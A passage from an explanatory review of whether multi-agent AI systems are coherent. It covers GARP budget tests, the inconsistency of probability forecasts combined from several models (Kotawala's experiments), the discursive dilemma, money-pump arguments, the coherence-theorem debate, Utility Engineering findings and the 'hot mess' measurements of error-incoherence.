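Andrews's review of the evidence, revised in August 2026, includes no GARP test of a multi-agent system's pooled choices. It would be easy to adapt the budget tasks by giving the same budgets to each agent alone and to the group, but the comparison with random choosers would have to change. The average of many random points on a budget line is close to its midpoint, where half the money goes to each good, and a buyer who always chooses the midpoint satisfies GARP. On the two budgets used here, one random chooser commits a violation 11 percent of the time, but the average of nine does so only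 0.2 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore compare a group's score with the scores of random choosers whose purchases go through the same pooling rule.

### Training models to satisfy the axioms

Andrews also proposes using the CCEI in training. A program would generate budgets, ask the model to spend them and add a penalty of 1 − CCEI to the training objective. This needs no human labels or correct answers. The model should keep the same role throughout each batch of budgets, because a grocery shopper and a pension manager have no reason to share preferences. Each batch should also present the budgets in several wordings, so that the penalty covers failures like GPT-3.5's with the reworded prices.

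Andrews stresses that the penalty can make a model consistent but can't make its goals good. The paper reports no training experiment. It also describes a stricter test for choices under uncertainty, which checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain a model's investments. A model can pass GARP and still fail this test. No one appears to have run it on a language model.

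Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that such a penalty might disturb training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that the CCEI is sensitive to how an experiment is designed. They put the axiom into the training data instead. They simulated 50,000 shoppers who each made 50 purchases, accepting a random purchase only if it and the earlier ones together satisfied GARP. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, a model that forecasts series of numbers, on these histories.

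The test was to have Chronos-2 predict the choices of 154 people in an earlier investment experiment with three goods. Fine-tuning reduced its error by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so data from consistent shoppers can improve predictions of people who are only roughly consistent. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning would make the model's own choices more consistent, because Chronos-2 only made forecasts.

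Training each model separately with the penalty may not make a system of several models consistent. In the example, each agent has a CCEI of 1 and would receive a penalty of zero, but the average of their purchases would still have a CCEI of 0.8, which violates GARP. A developer who wants the system to be consistent would have to calculate the penalty from its pooled purchases or choose a pooling rule that preserves GARP.

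## Probability forecasts assembled from several models

A forecasting system can contradict itself even if no model in it does. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) adjusted forecasts from four models so that each model's answers were consistent, then built combined forecasts by taking different answers from different models. Between 33 and 94 percent of the combined forecasts were inconsistent, depending on how the questions were linked.

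Probability forecasts don't rank options, so they have no preference cycles. They are consistent if their numbers obey the rules of probability, which require, for example, that the chances of rain and of no rain add up to 1.

### The discursive dilemma

Majority votes on yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, called the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three judges check whether a source supports a claim, which requires that the source be reliable and that it state the claim:

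| | Is it reliable? | Does it state the claim? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is logically consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In a Condorcet cycle, the majority likewise accepts "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" but rejects "A is better than C".

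Averaging avoids the contradiction. If a yes counts as a probability of 1 and a no as 0, the averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These are consistent, because two events with a probability of 2/3 each can occur together as little as 1/3 of the time. The contradiction appears only when the majority rule rounds each average to a yes or a no. Forecasts are already probabilities and don't need rounding, but a system's forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other if they come from different models.

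### Copying answers from different models

Kotawala used 469 sets of linked questions. A *negation* pairs a question about an event with one about its opposite. A *conjunction* has a question about each of two events and a third about whether both happen, while in a *disjunction* the third is about whether at least one happens. A *partition* is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, such as the possible winners of an election. There were 134 sets of each of the first three types, and 67 partitions from the prediction market Polymarket.

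The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model estimated every probability eight times. A program averaged each model's estimates and then adjusted the averages within each set of questions as little as possible to make them consistent. For each question, it then picked a model at random and used that model's adjusted answer. Doing this four times for each set produced 1,876 combined forecasts.

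Suppose model 1 gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.4, while model 2 gives rain 0.4 and no rain 0.6. Each forecast is consistent because its probabilities add up to 1. If the system takes the probability of rain from model 1 and the probability of no rain from model 2, it gives 0.6 to each of two outcomes that can't both happen, for a total of 1.2.

The *residual* is the distance from a combined forecast to the nearest consistent one. In this example, the consistent forecasts are the pairs of probabilities that add up to 1, and the nearest pair to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5):

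residual = √((0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.6 − 0.5)²) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14

The combined forecast makes 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bettor who buys both at that price pays 1.20 and gets back 1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

Kotawala had to adjust the models' answers first because a single model's forecasts are often inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events generated from stock returns and calculated the largest profit that someone betting against each model could guarantee. The models were substantially inconsistent, and more so when the events had richer logical links. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the inconsistency tenfold.

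*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires, for example, that the chance of a flight being late equal the average of its chances in good and bad weather, weighted by how likely each kind of weather is. How closely the models' probabilities followed the law varied about 4.5-fold. Unless an analysis adjusts for these differences, a contradiction in a combined forecast could come from the individual models rather than from combining them.

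### When consistent parts guarantee a consistent whole

Kotawala proves that consistent parts guarantee a consistent whole exactly when every possible combination of consistent parts is consistent. Suppose one model gives the chances that it will and won't rain, and another gives the chances that a candidate will win and lose an election. No rule links the weather to the election, so any consistent weather forecast can be combined with any consistent election forecast without contradiction. If different models give the two weather chances, each part is a single number. Any number from 0 to 1 is consistent by itself, but most pairs don't add up to 1, as the two chances must.

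If some combination of forecasts is inconsistent, the models could produce it by each giving its own part, so there can be no guarantee of consistency. The theorem therefore nearly restates the problem, and it doesn't predict how often contradictions occur. But developers can apply it by checking whether any logical link connects questions that go to different models.

Averaging the complete forecasts of all the models avoids the failure. In the weather example, the average of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). If every model's probabilities add up to 1 over a partition and satisfy the limits on conjunctions and disjunctions, the averages do too. Some models may get more weight than others, but the weights must be the same for every question in the set. Copying breaks this condition because it gives model 1 all the weight on rain and model 2 all the weight on no rain.

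Averaging the models' probabilities for each outcome of a partition keeps the total at 1, but taking the median may not. If three models give the outcomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the median for each outcome is 0.3, and the total is 0.9. The opposite was true for budgets, where averaging two agents' purchases could create a GARP violation and taking the median prevented it.

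Averaging four models takes four times as many calls as sending each question to one specialist, because every model has to answer every question. A developer who uses specialists probably wants to avoid those extra calls.

### How often combined forecasts were inconsistent

The results for random assignment were as follows. The residuals are averages over somewhat smaller samples than the percentages.

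| Link | Inconsistent forecasts | Residual without adjusting the models | Residual after adjusting each model | Residual with four runs of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 66% | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| Conjunction | 33% | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Disjunction | 43% | 0.110 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Partition | 94% | 0.312 | 0.098 | 0.058 |

The percentages largely reflect how strictly each logical relation constrains the probabilities. If two models disagree at all about an event, their forecasts for the event and its negation will usually be inconsistent, because the two probabilities must add up to exactly 1. Random assignment sends both questions to the same model a quarter of the time, and those forecasts are always consistent. The 66 percent of negations that were inconsistent therefore make up about 88 percent of those that mixed two models. A conjunction leaves more room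 for disagreement. If two events have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that both happen can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

The percentages also include tiny errors. Among the 1,770 forecasts that Kotawala could compare with actual outcomes, half had a residual of 0.004 or less. A quarter had a residual above 0.154, a value slightly worse than the one in the weather example.

Adjusting each model's forecasts before combining them cut the mean residual on partitions by about two thirds, which suggests that most of the inconsistency there was already in the individual models. On negations, the adjustment removed only a fifth, so most of the inconsistency came from combining the forecasts.

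The size of the residual depends on how much the models disagree. For a negation under random assignment, the average squared residual is half the sum of the variances of the models' answers to the two questions. In the weather example, both variances are 0.01, so the average is also 0.01. Averaging over the assignments gives the same result, because half of them mix the models and have a squared residual of 0.02, while the other half have no residual. Similar formulas for the other links came within 7 percent of the observed values for disjunctions and partitions but were too high for conjunctions. Correlated errors, like those of the judges on panels, reduce disagreement, so they would make the residual smaller without making the forecasts more accurate.

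### One model run four times

Kotawala tested whether the failure requires different models by treating four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 as four models. The residual was 22 to 60 percent as large as with four different models, so differences between models account for much of the inconsistency but not all of it.

The rest could be random variation between runs. Kotawala tried to rule this out by switching off the randomness in the model's answers, and the residual on negations rose to 0.096, almost as high as with different models. This doesn't rule out variation between runs, because if all four runs had given the same answers, their adjusted forecasts would have been identical, and taking each forecast from any of the runs would have produced a consistent set. Either the runs still differed considerably, or this control didn't adjust each run's answers first.

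A test with three different models gives clearer evidence about the main experiment. Increasing the number of estimates per question from 8 to 32 barely changed the residual, which should have fallen if it came mainly from noise in the estimates.

### Larger models and fixed assignments

Kotawala repeated the partition test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 (without its reasoning mode), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Of the 268 combined forecasts, 97.8 percent were inconsistent, compared with 94 percent for the smaller models. The mean residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072, and about a quarter of the forecasts had a residual above 0.10. The stronger models therefore contradicted each other by smaller amounts, but not less often. These were strong models in spring 2026, and newer ones may disagree less.

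Kotawala also tried a fixed assignment of questions to models. The share of inconsistent partitions fell to 36 percent, but the share of inconsistent negations rose to 98.5 percent, probably because the two opposite questions now always went to different models. The paper attributes the improvement on partitions to one model answering for all the outcomes. That can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts copied entirely from one adjusted model would never have been inconsistent.

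### Moving to the nearest consistent forecast

Kotawala proposes repairing the combined forecast by replacing it with the nearest consistent one. For a partition, the program subtracts the same amount from every probability so that the total is 1, with a further correction if any would fall below zero. When an event and its negation are split between two models, the repaired forecast is exactly the average of the models' complete forecasts. In the weather example, repair and averaging both give 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain.

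The repair can't increase the squared error as long as the outcomes are recorded correctly, because what happens is always logically consistent. If it rains in the example, the original forecast has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and the repaired forecast has 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The difference, 0.02, equals the square of the residual. In general, the squared error falls by at least the square of the residual.

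In practice, the gain in accuracy was small. The average squared error per question was around 0.2, and it fell by 0.014 on negations, 0.008 on conjunctions and 0.005 on partitions. It rose by 0.003 on disjunctions, which Kotawala attributes to wrongly recorded outcomes. The paper also reports an overall improvement of 0.018. An overall average can't be larger than the improvement for every type of link, so that figure must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that adds up the errors in a set.

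How much a bettor gained depended on how they used the forecasts. On 1,252 forecasts in which exactly one event happened, a bettor who divided a stake in proportion to the stated probabilities gained an average of 0.168 in the logarithm of the payoff. Under two other betting rules, which themselves correct inconsistent probabilities, the average gain was only 0.006 and could have been due to chance.

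A consistent forecast may still be of little use. In the worst negation pair, Claude gave an event a probability of 0.84 and Llama gave its opposite 0.89. The repair changes these to about 0.48 and 0.52, which are consistent but no longer show that two confident models disagreed.

### Showing the models the constraint

Kotawala also tested repairs that let the models see more of the problem. These tests used another collection of partitions, and in the basic version each model saw only its own outcome:

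| Repair | Mean residual before | Mean residual after | Requests to models per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for each outcome | 0.260 | 0.283 | 1, plus a search |
| All outcomes listed in the prompt | 0.235 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Outcomes listed, with a reminder that they must add up to 1 | 0.235 | 0.081 | 1 |
| Another model combines the answers | 0.214 | 0.028 | 1, plus one per partition |
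| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a planner | 0.235 | 0.004 to 0.009 | 4.7 to 4.9 |
| GPT-5.5 as a planner | 0.235 | 0 | 6.5 to 7.0 |
| Nearest consistent forecast | 0.214 | 0 | 1 |

Listing the outcomes made the largest difference among the prompts, and the reminder about the total added no significant improvement. The search results were tested on only 30 partitions, compared with 100 for each of the other rows. In 20 of those 30, they left the residual unchanged or made it worse.

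The models in these tests didn't give complete forecasts, so Kotawala couldn't adjust them first. In one case, four models each estimated the chance that the largest US initial public offering by an AI start-up in 2026 would come from a different part of the industry. Their answers were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50. The total was above 1 for 88 of the 100 partitions in the same simulation. If every model's probabilities for a full partition added up to 1, randomly assigning outcomes to models would give totals that average 1. The models therefore overestimated the probability of outcomes they saw in isolation, and listing the alternatives probably helped by correcting this as well as by reducing disagreement between models.

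Another test on 20 partitions gave each model the list of outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other models' first estimates. The mean residual fell from 0.519 to 0.298. The residual fell for 16 partitions, rose for three, and never reached zero. Because the models saw the rule and the estimates together, the test can't separate their effects. The starting mean was also more than twice the 0.231 from random assignment on the same partitions, and the paper only partly explains this gap.

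### Systems with a planner

Kotawala's paper has a single author, and most of its evidence comes from simulated systems. In the main experiment, all four models answered every question, and a random draw decided which answers to keep. A real system would choose specialists deliberately and might never send an event and its opposite to different models. The high rates of inconsistency therefore apply when a system sends linked questions to different models, not to forecasting systems in general.

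Two small tests used setups closer to a real agent. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as a planner that chose a specialist for each outcome and wrote the background for its prompt. The mean residual on 20 partitions was 0.113, about half the value under random assignment, but all 20 forecasts were still inconsistent.

In the other test, the planner could question the specialists repeatedly and then submit the final probabilities itself. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, only 3 to 5 percent of the forecasts were inconsistent, and with GPT-5.5 none of 200 were, probably because one model had seen all the answers and wrote the whole forecast. This method took five to seven times as many requests as asking one specialist about each outcome. The test measured consistency, so it doesn't show whether the planners' forecasts were more accurate.

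Moving to the nearest consistent forecast takes about a millisecond and no extra requests. However, Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison gives this method an advantage, because the program received an exact list of the links between the questions while the models had to work them out from the text. When a planner assigns tasks in ordinary prose, such a list may not exist, and Kotawala leaves open how a program could recover the links from the conversation.

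## What inconsistent verdicts imply about a system's goals

A bettor can make a guaranteed profit from inconsistent forecasts, and a trader can do much the same with cyclic preferences. This gives some support to the idea that a panel with cyclic majorities is less goal-directed than its members. But the idea holds only if the verdicts are preferences about what happens, the system acts on them, and doing so leads to a loss that its members would have avoided on their own.

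### The money pump

In the standard example, from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), someone starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They trade A for C and C for B, then pay a small sum to trade B for A. They now have A again but less money, and the cycle can be repeated.

The three judges who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB can lose money this way as a group. Suppose they own A, decide every trade by majority vote, and pay 1 for each trade:

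| Offer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| B in exchange for C | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| A in exchange for B | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |

The group ends up with A again and has lost 3, which all three judges consider worse than refusing every offer. Any judge acting alone would have done better, because it would have ended up with its favourite. Judge 1 would have kept A, judge 2 would have stopped at B and judge 3 at C. This is the strongest argument that a composite can be less goal-directed than its parts.

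The loss from a money pump occurs only if the group receives repeated offers, considers each one in isolation, and trades according to verdicts that stay the same. A judge that compares two summaries for a leaderboard has nothing to trade, so nobody can exploit it this way. An agent that keeps revising a plan is more exposed. If it replaces the current version whenever a panel prefers the new one, it can go from A to C to B and back to A, spending resources on every revision, even with no trader involved.

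Chadwick and colleagues (2025), whom Andrews cites, observe that money pumps can also exploit the intransitive preferences of single language models. A composite that loses money this way is therefore not necessarily worse than its members.

### Planning ahead

Foresight can stop the simple pump if the group knows which offers are coming and the trader leaves as soon as the group refuses one. A group holding B will pay to get A, so accepting B means ending up with A. A majority prefers C to A, so the group keeps C and pays only once. Reasoning this way, from the last choice to the first, is called *backward induction*.

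Rabinowicz (2000) argues in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a persistent trader can still win. Suppose the trader makes three offers whatever the group does, each time offering the option that beats the one the group holds. The group will accept the last offer. It will also accept the second, because accepting leaves it one step further round the cycle at the end, and a majority always prefers the next step. The group will therefore end up with B if it refuses the first offer and A if it accepts. A majority prefers A to B, so the group accepts all three offers and loses 3 after all.

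Backward induction assumes that agents would keep trusting their future rationality even after a choice that only an irrational agent would have made. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find this assumption implausible and present a money pump that doesn't depend on it.

Another defence against the money pump is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute chooser can't be exploited but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. Gustafsson also argues against this defence. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related objection that the standard pump works only on someone who treats each choice as the final one.

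For software, whether the program has a plan matters more than whether rationality requires one. A developer could store the group's past holdings and block any trade that would return it to one of them. The group would then go from A to C to B and stop, although a majority would still vote to swap B for A. An evaluator who saw only the cyclic votes would wrongly predict that the system could be money-pumped.

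### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI risk have often made the stronger claim that theorems prove an agent is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy, one worse than another it could have followed, unless it acts as if it maximises *expected utility*. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems usually cited has this conclusion.

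The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions. *Completeness* means that the agent can rank any two options, possibly as equal. *Transitivity* means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Independence* means that the preference between two options doesn't change when each is combined with the same chance of a third. *Continuity* means that no option is so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs any difference between other options. The theorem doesn't involve trades or losses.

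Gustafsson argues for each condition with a separate money pump. He finds compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a weaker argument for continuity. His argument is partly compatible with Thornley's criticism. One can accept that no theorem proves the general claim and still think that money pumps support it, if one also accepts the pumps' assumptions about offers and choices.

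A panel can avoid being money-pumped without having a utility function. Suppose the three judges start with A and trade only when all of them agree. They disagree about every pair, so they keep A. The panel has no preference between A and C, but it isn't indifferent either, because adding a small bonus to C would not persuade judge 1 to give up A. This violates completeness. But every judge considers each accepted trade an improvement, so no series of trades can leave the panel with something they all consider worse than what they had. However, the panel may keep a mediocre option because one judge objects to every alternative.

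*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) supplies the missing theorem for a simplified setting in which each action fully determines what happens next and values concern only the final state. This setting excludes a judge whose verdicts don't affect any later state.

### Verdicts about text and preferences about outcomes

Most of the cycles measured so far concern the quality of texts. A judge that picks the clearer of two summaries is applying a standard, and its verdict need not reflect a goal. An inconsistent standard may make its rankings unreliable, but it is little evidence of what the judge would do as an agent.

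For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled several answers, and pooled these into a probability that the model prefers one event to the other. The probability that a random triple of events formed a cycle fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1 percent for the largest.

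Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models are more decisive, which may explain part of this fall. They appear to calculate the cycle rate by sampling verdicts with the observed probabilities. If so, a model that chose A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.7 each would have a cycle rate of 21 percent, even though its leanings are transitive. At 0.99, the rate would be 1 percent.

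Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility and its own amount of noise, and tested how well this predicted language models' choices. Accuracy rose with model scale. Chawla and colleagues, who propose hidden orderings instead, cite this study as an example of the single noisy ordering they reject. However, their test only rejects noise that is the same for every item, so it doesn't rule out Mazeika and colleagues' utility model, which lets the noise differ.

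Stated preferences also have to guide action before they count as goals. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. Just over 60 percent of the time, the largest models named the option with the highest utility, as estimated from their earlier verdicts. This is evidence of an imperfect link between stated preferences and choices, but the models were still only answering questions, not acting.

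The study tested single models and found that the utilities of larger models were more similar to each other. If this holds for the models on a panel, their majority votes should contain fewer Condorcet cycles, but their shared flaws will be harder to outvote. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, and a panel of models with similar utilities could reproduce that ranking with perfect consistency.

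### Consistency without a goal, and a goal with cycles

A program that sorts files by name ranks them transitively but has no goal. The same is true of a judge that always prefers the longer answer. To show that a system pursues what it ranks highly, researchers have to observe how it acts, preferably in situations where it must change its behaviour to get the same result.

A system can also pursue a goal reliably even if its verdicts contain cycles. Suppose a panel chooses between delivery routes two at a time. Three routes take 60, 61 and 62 minutes, and the votes among them form a cycle because the judges differ over tolls, traffic and fuel. All three beat a fourth route that takes three hours. If the winner of each vote goes on to the next, the order of the votes decides which fast route is chosen, but the slow one never is. The delivery takes at most two minutes longer than it would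 by the fastest route. Yet one of the four possible sets of three routes is cyclic, and that 25 percent rate is the average that coin flips would produce. A system that ranked the routes alphabetically would have no cycles but might choose the slow route.

A cycle therefore matters more when the options in it differ more. If the three routes took 60, 120 and 180 minutes, the same pattern of votes could triple the delivery time. The cycle count is the same in both cases, so an evaluator also needs to know how much worse the chosen option can be than the best one.

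### Where the system ends

The answer also depends on what counts as the system's output. If the three-judge panel outputs its majority vote on each pair, the output is cyclic. If a further step scores each answer by the votes it wins, the same judges and votes produce a three-way tie. An alphabetical tie-break then turns that tie into the ranking A, B, C.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as one in which a main agent divides up a task, other agents do the parts, and the main agent pools the results into one outcome, for instance by a vote. On this definition, a cycle among the agents' votes is an internal matter unless it affects the outcome.

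That seems right if nothing acts on the individual votes. But a scoring step does not always prevent inconsistent behaviour. Suppose the system recalculates the scores for each choice, using only the options on offer. With two options, the one that wins the majority vote also gets more points. The system will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the money pump works as before. To avoid this, the system has to score all three options together, store the result and use it for every later choice.

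It is also unclear what counts as a component. A developer may count each model as one, although Chawla and colleagues suspect that a single model behaves like a mixture of orderings. The roles one model plays may also count as separate components, and Andrews recommends testing each role on its own. Disagreement between roles becomes a problem when the system has to make one decision for all of them.

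### How groups become consistent

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms consistent beliefs and goals and acts on them. The discursive dilemma shows that majority voting on every issue can't guarantee such consistency.

One remedy is to vote only on the conditions and derive the conclusion from them. In the earlier example, the group would accept that the source supports the claim, although two of the three judges disagree. The group becomes consistent by departing from the majority on that issue. A panel could resolve a preference cycle in the same way, by accepting the majorities for A over B and B over C and concluding that A is better than C, which overrules the two judges who prefer C. The result depends on which majorities the panel accepts first, just as the order of votes decides the winner in a cycle.

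List and Pettit also describe groups that hold a trial vote, notice an inconsistency and reconsider. For such a group, a cycle in the trial vote would be weak evidence of how the group finally acts. The argument shows that a group can be consistent where simple majorities are not, but not that the group is right or that any particular multi-agent system reconsiders in this way.

### Capable systems as a "hot mess"

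The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues in an essay that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent. To test this "hot mess" theory, Sohl-Dickstein asked four volunteers to list a total of 60 machine-learning models, organisms, people and institutions. Five scientists ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explains each entity's behaviour. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

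This might suggest that large composites, such as companies, are less coherent than small ones. However, Sohl-Dickstein also considers that organisations may be more coherent than individual people, because their rules direct many people towards one goal. If so, he suggests, building frameworks in which many models work together might be better than making each model more powerful. The survey can't settle this. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot.

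In the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter pointed out that the choice of organisations could by itself make the more intelligent ones look less coherent. Suppose intelligence and coherence are unrelated, and half of all organisations are high on each. If people only think of organisations that are high on at least one, then every less intelligent organisation on their list is coherent, but only half of the more intelligent ones are. Others suspected that the scientists had ranked how simple each entity is to describe, which is different from how coherently it pursues goals. An oak tree, for example, is easy to describe, but it won't pull a lever to get water.

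A less coherent agent can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly capability multiplied by the share of it that serves a consistent purpose. By that measure, an agent with a capability of 100 that directs 30 percent of it toward a consistent purpose achieves more than an agent with a capability of 10 that directs 80 percent.

### Errors that vary and errors that persist

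Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer, and also among the longer attempts at a given question, even though those were about as accurate as the shorter ones. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible, in which case the pattern reflects the questions rather than the models.

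The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A nearly perfect model would score as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as coherent. In the replies, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Another defended the main findings and argued that a model with random errors is at least less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

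These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A large model can have few cycles in its stated preferences and make few mistakes, even if most of those mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

In the experiment most relevant to composites, Hägele and colleagues gave one model, o4-mini, difficult science questions, collected 320 answers per question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias didn't change. If one answer has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 0.009 and the error-incoherence to about 9 percent. By this measure, the composite is much more coherent than a single answer, but it is just as biased. If the answers are all biased towards the same wrong goal, the composite will pursue that goal more consistently.

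Hägele and colleagues caution that averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, since they usually can't undo an action and try again. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, also can't detect preference cycles. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C, and the three-judge panel always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These verdicts form a cycle, but the panel's only error is the last verdict, which it repeats every time, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is zero. A judge that draws a new random ranking on each run never produces a cycle within a run, but variance makes up half of its squared error. Pooling can therefore make a system's answers more repeatable and still give it a cycle that none of its members had.
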